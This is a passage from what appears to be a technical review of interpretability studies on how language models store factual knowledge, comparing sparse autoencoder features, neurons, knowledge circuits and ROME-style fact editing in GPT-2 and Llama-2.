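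The erasure experiment avoids the reconstruction problem because both methods changed the model's weights. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,500 invented private facts, each worded six ways, then tried to remove them. Editing by features made the models fail on about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the rewordings, compared with 65% and 25% for editing by neurons. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions after the feature-based edits, but only 20% after the neuron-based ones. These differences are large, but a fair comparison of features and neurons would also require both methods to set the same number of weights to zero.

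In an earlier study, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) found no such advantage. They tried to change a city's country in the model without changing its continent, and the reverse. Using 40 cities whose names are single tokens, they copied selected parts of the residual stream at one city's name into the run for another city. If the parts for "country" come from Tokyo and the rest from Toronto, the model should place the city in Japan but still in North America. The score is the average accuracy on the country and continent questions.

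At layer 1, single coordinates of the residual stream scored 71% and 72% on the two tasks. The best of four autoencoders scored 73% on both, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%. A method that learned directions from examples of the desired answers scored 94% and 96%. The paper calls the coordinates neurons, but they are not MLP neurons. They are also a weak baseline. To change the country, the procedure copied 89% of them, and the continent stayed correct in only 46% of cases, so it did little more than copy the whole vector.

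The supervised method's high score shows that GPT-2 small keeps the two facts about a city in largely separate directions at the city's name, though neither single coordinates nor the features of these autoencoders matched those directions well. Because the result is about activations, it shows which information the model has at that position but not which weights supplied it. The Gemma-2 autoencoders may be better, and Chaudhary and Geiger's test would be a good way to check.

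### Circuits of heads and MLPs

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, gave up the search for a single location. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, each later component receives the sum of all the earlier outputs, and an edge represents one term in this sum. The researchers removed one edge at a time by setting its term to zero and scored the effect on the correct answer $o$:

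$$S(e) = \log P(o) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

If the score was below a threshold, they removed the edge permanently before testing the next one. The remaining edges formed the knowledge circuit, which contained less than 10% of the full graph in GPT-2 Medium. To test the circuit, they ran it alone and checked whether the correct answer was among its ten most probable tokens. The table shows the results for the four factual relations with the clearest link to places and languages. For every fact used to build these circuits, the full model had also placed the correct answer among its ten most probable tokens.

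| Relation | Edges in the circuit | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person to native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Across all 14 kinds of knowledge tested, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the facts used to build them and 0.47 on other facts, where the full model averaged 0.44. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

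It is odd that a small part of the model does better than the whole. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit contains the relevant knowledge and other components add noise. But a circuit that only favours the names of languages would produce the same improvement, because its top ten predictions could often include the right language without using the country at all. Comparing the circuit with random ones can't rule this out, because a model stops working when most of its edges are removed at random. Checking whether the circuit ranks "French" above "German" for France, and the reverse for Germany, would distinguish the two explanations.

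In a GPT-2 model given the prompt "The official language of France is", "French" becomes the top candidate at the prediction position after the MLP in layer 17. One head that feeds this MLP, in layer 14, attends to the relation and produces words such as "language". Another attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". This fits the idea that knowledge neurons act on information that attention has already brought from the subject, but it is only one example.

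Yao and colleagues also examined circuits after edits. When they used ROME to make "Intel" the answer to a question about a controller, an attention head that had previously copied the word "controller" from the subject began to extract "Intel" instead. The edited model then also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. They also edited a model to change a person's home country from France to China. The model then answered "China" when asked for the currency or the capital of that person's home country. If the edit had changed the fact, the model should have answered with the Chinese currency and Beijing, so the edit mainly made it favour the word "China".

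Some edits behave differently. After ROME edited Llama-2 to give Galician as the official language of the Soviet Union, the model also named a Galician city as the capital. Favouring the word "Galician" would not be enough to produce that city's name, so the edit seems to have changed what the model associates with the subject. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes CaKE, a later editor that addresses the first kind of failure by using circuits to guide the model to apply an edited fact in further reasoning.
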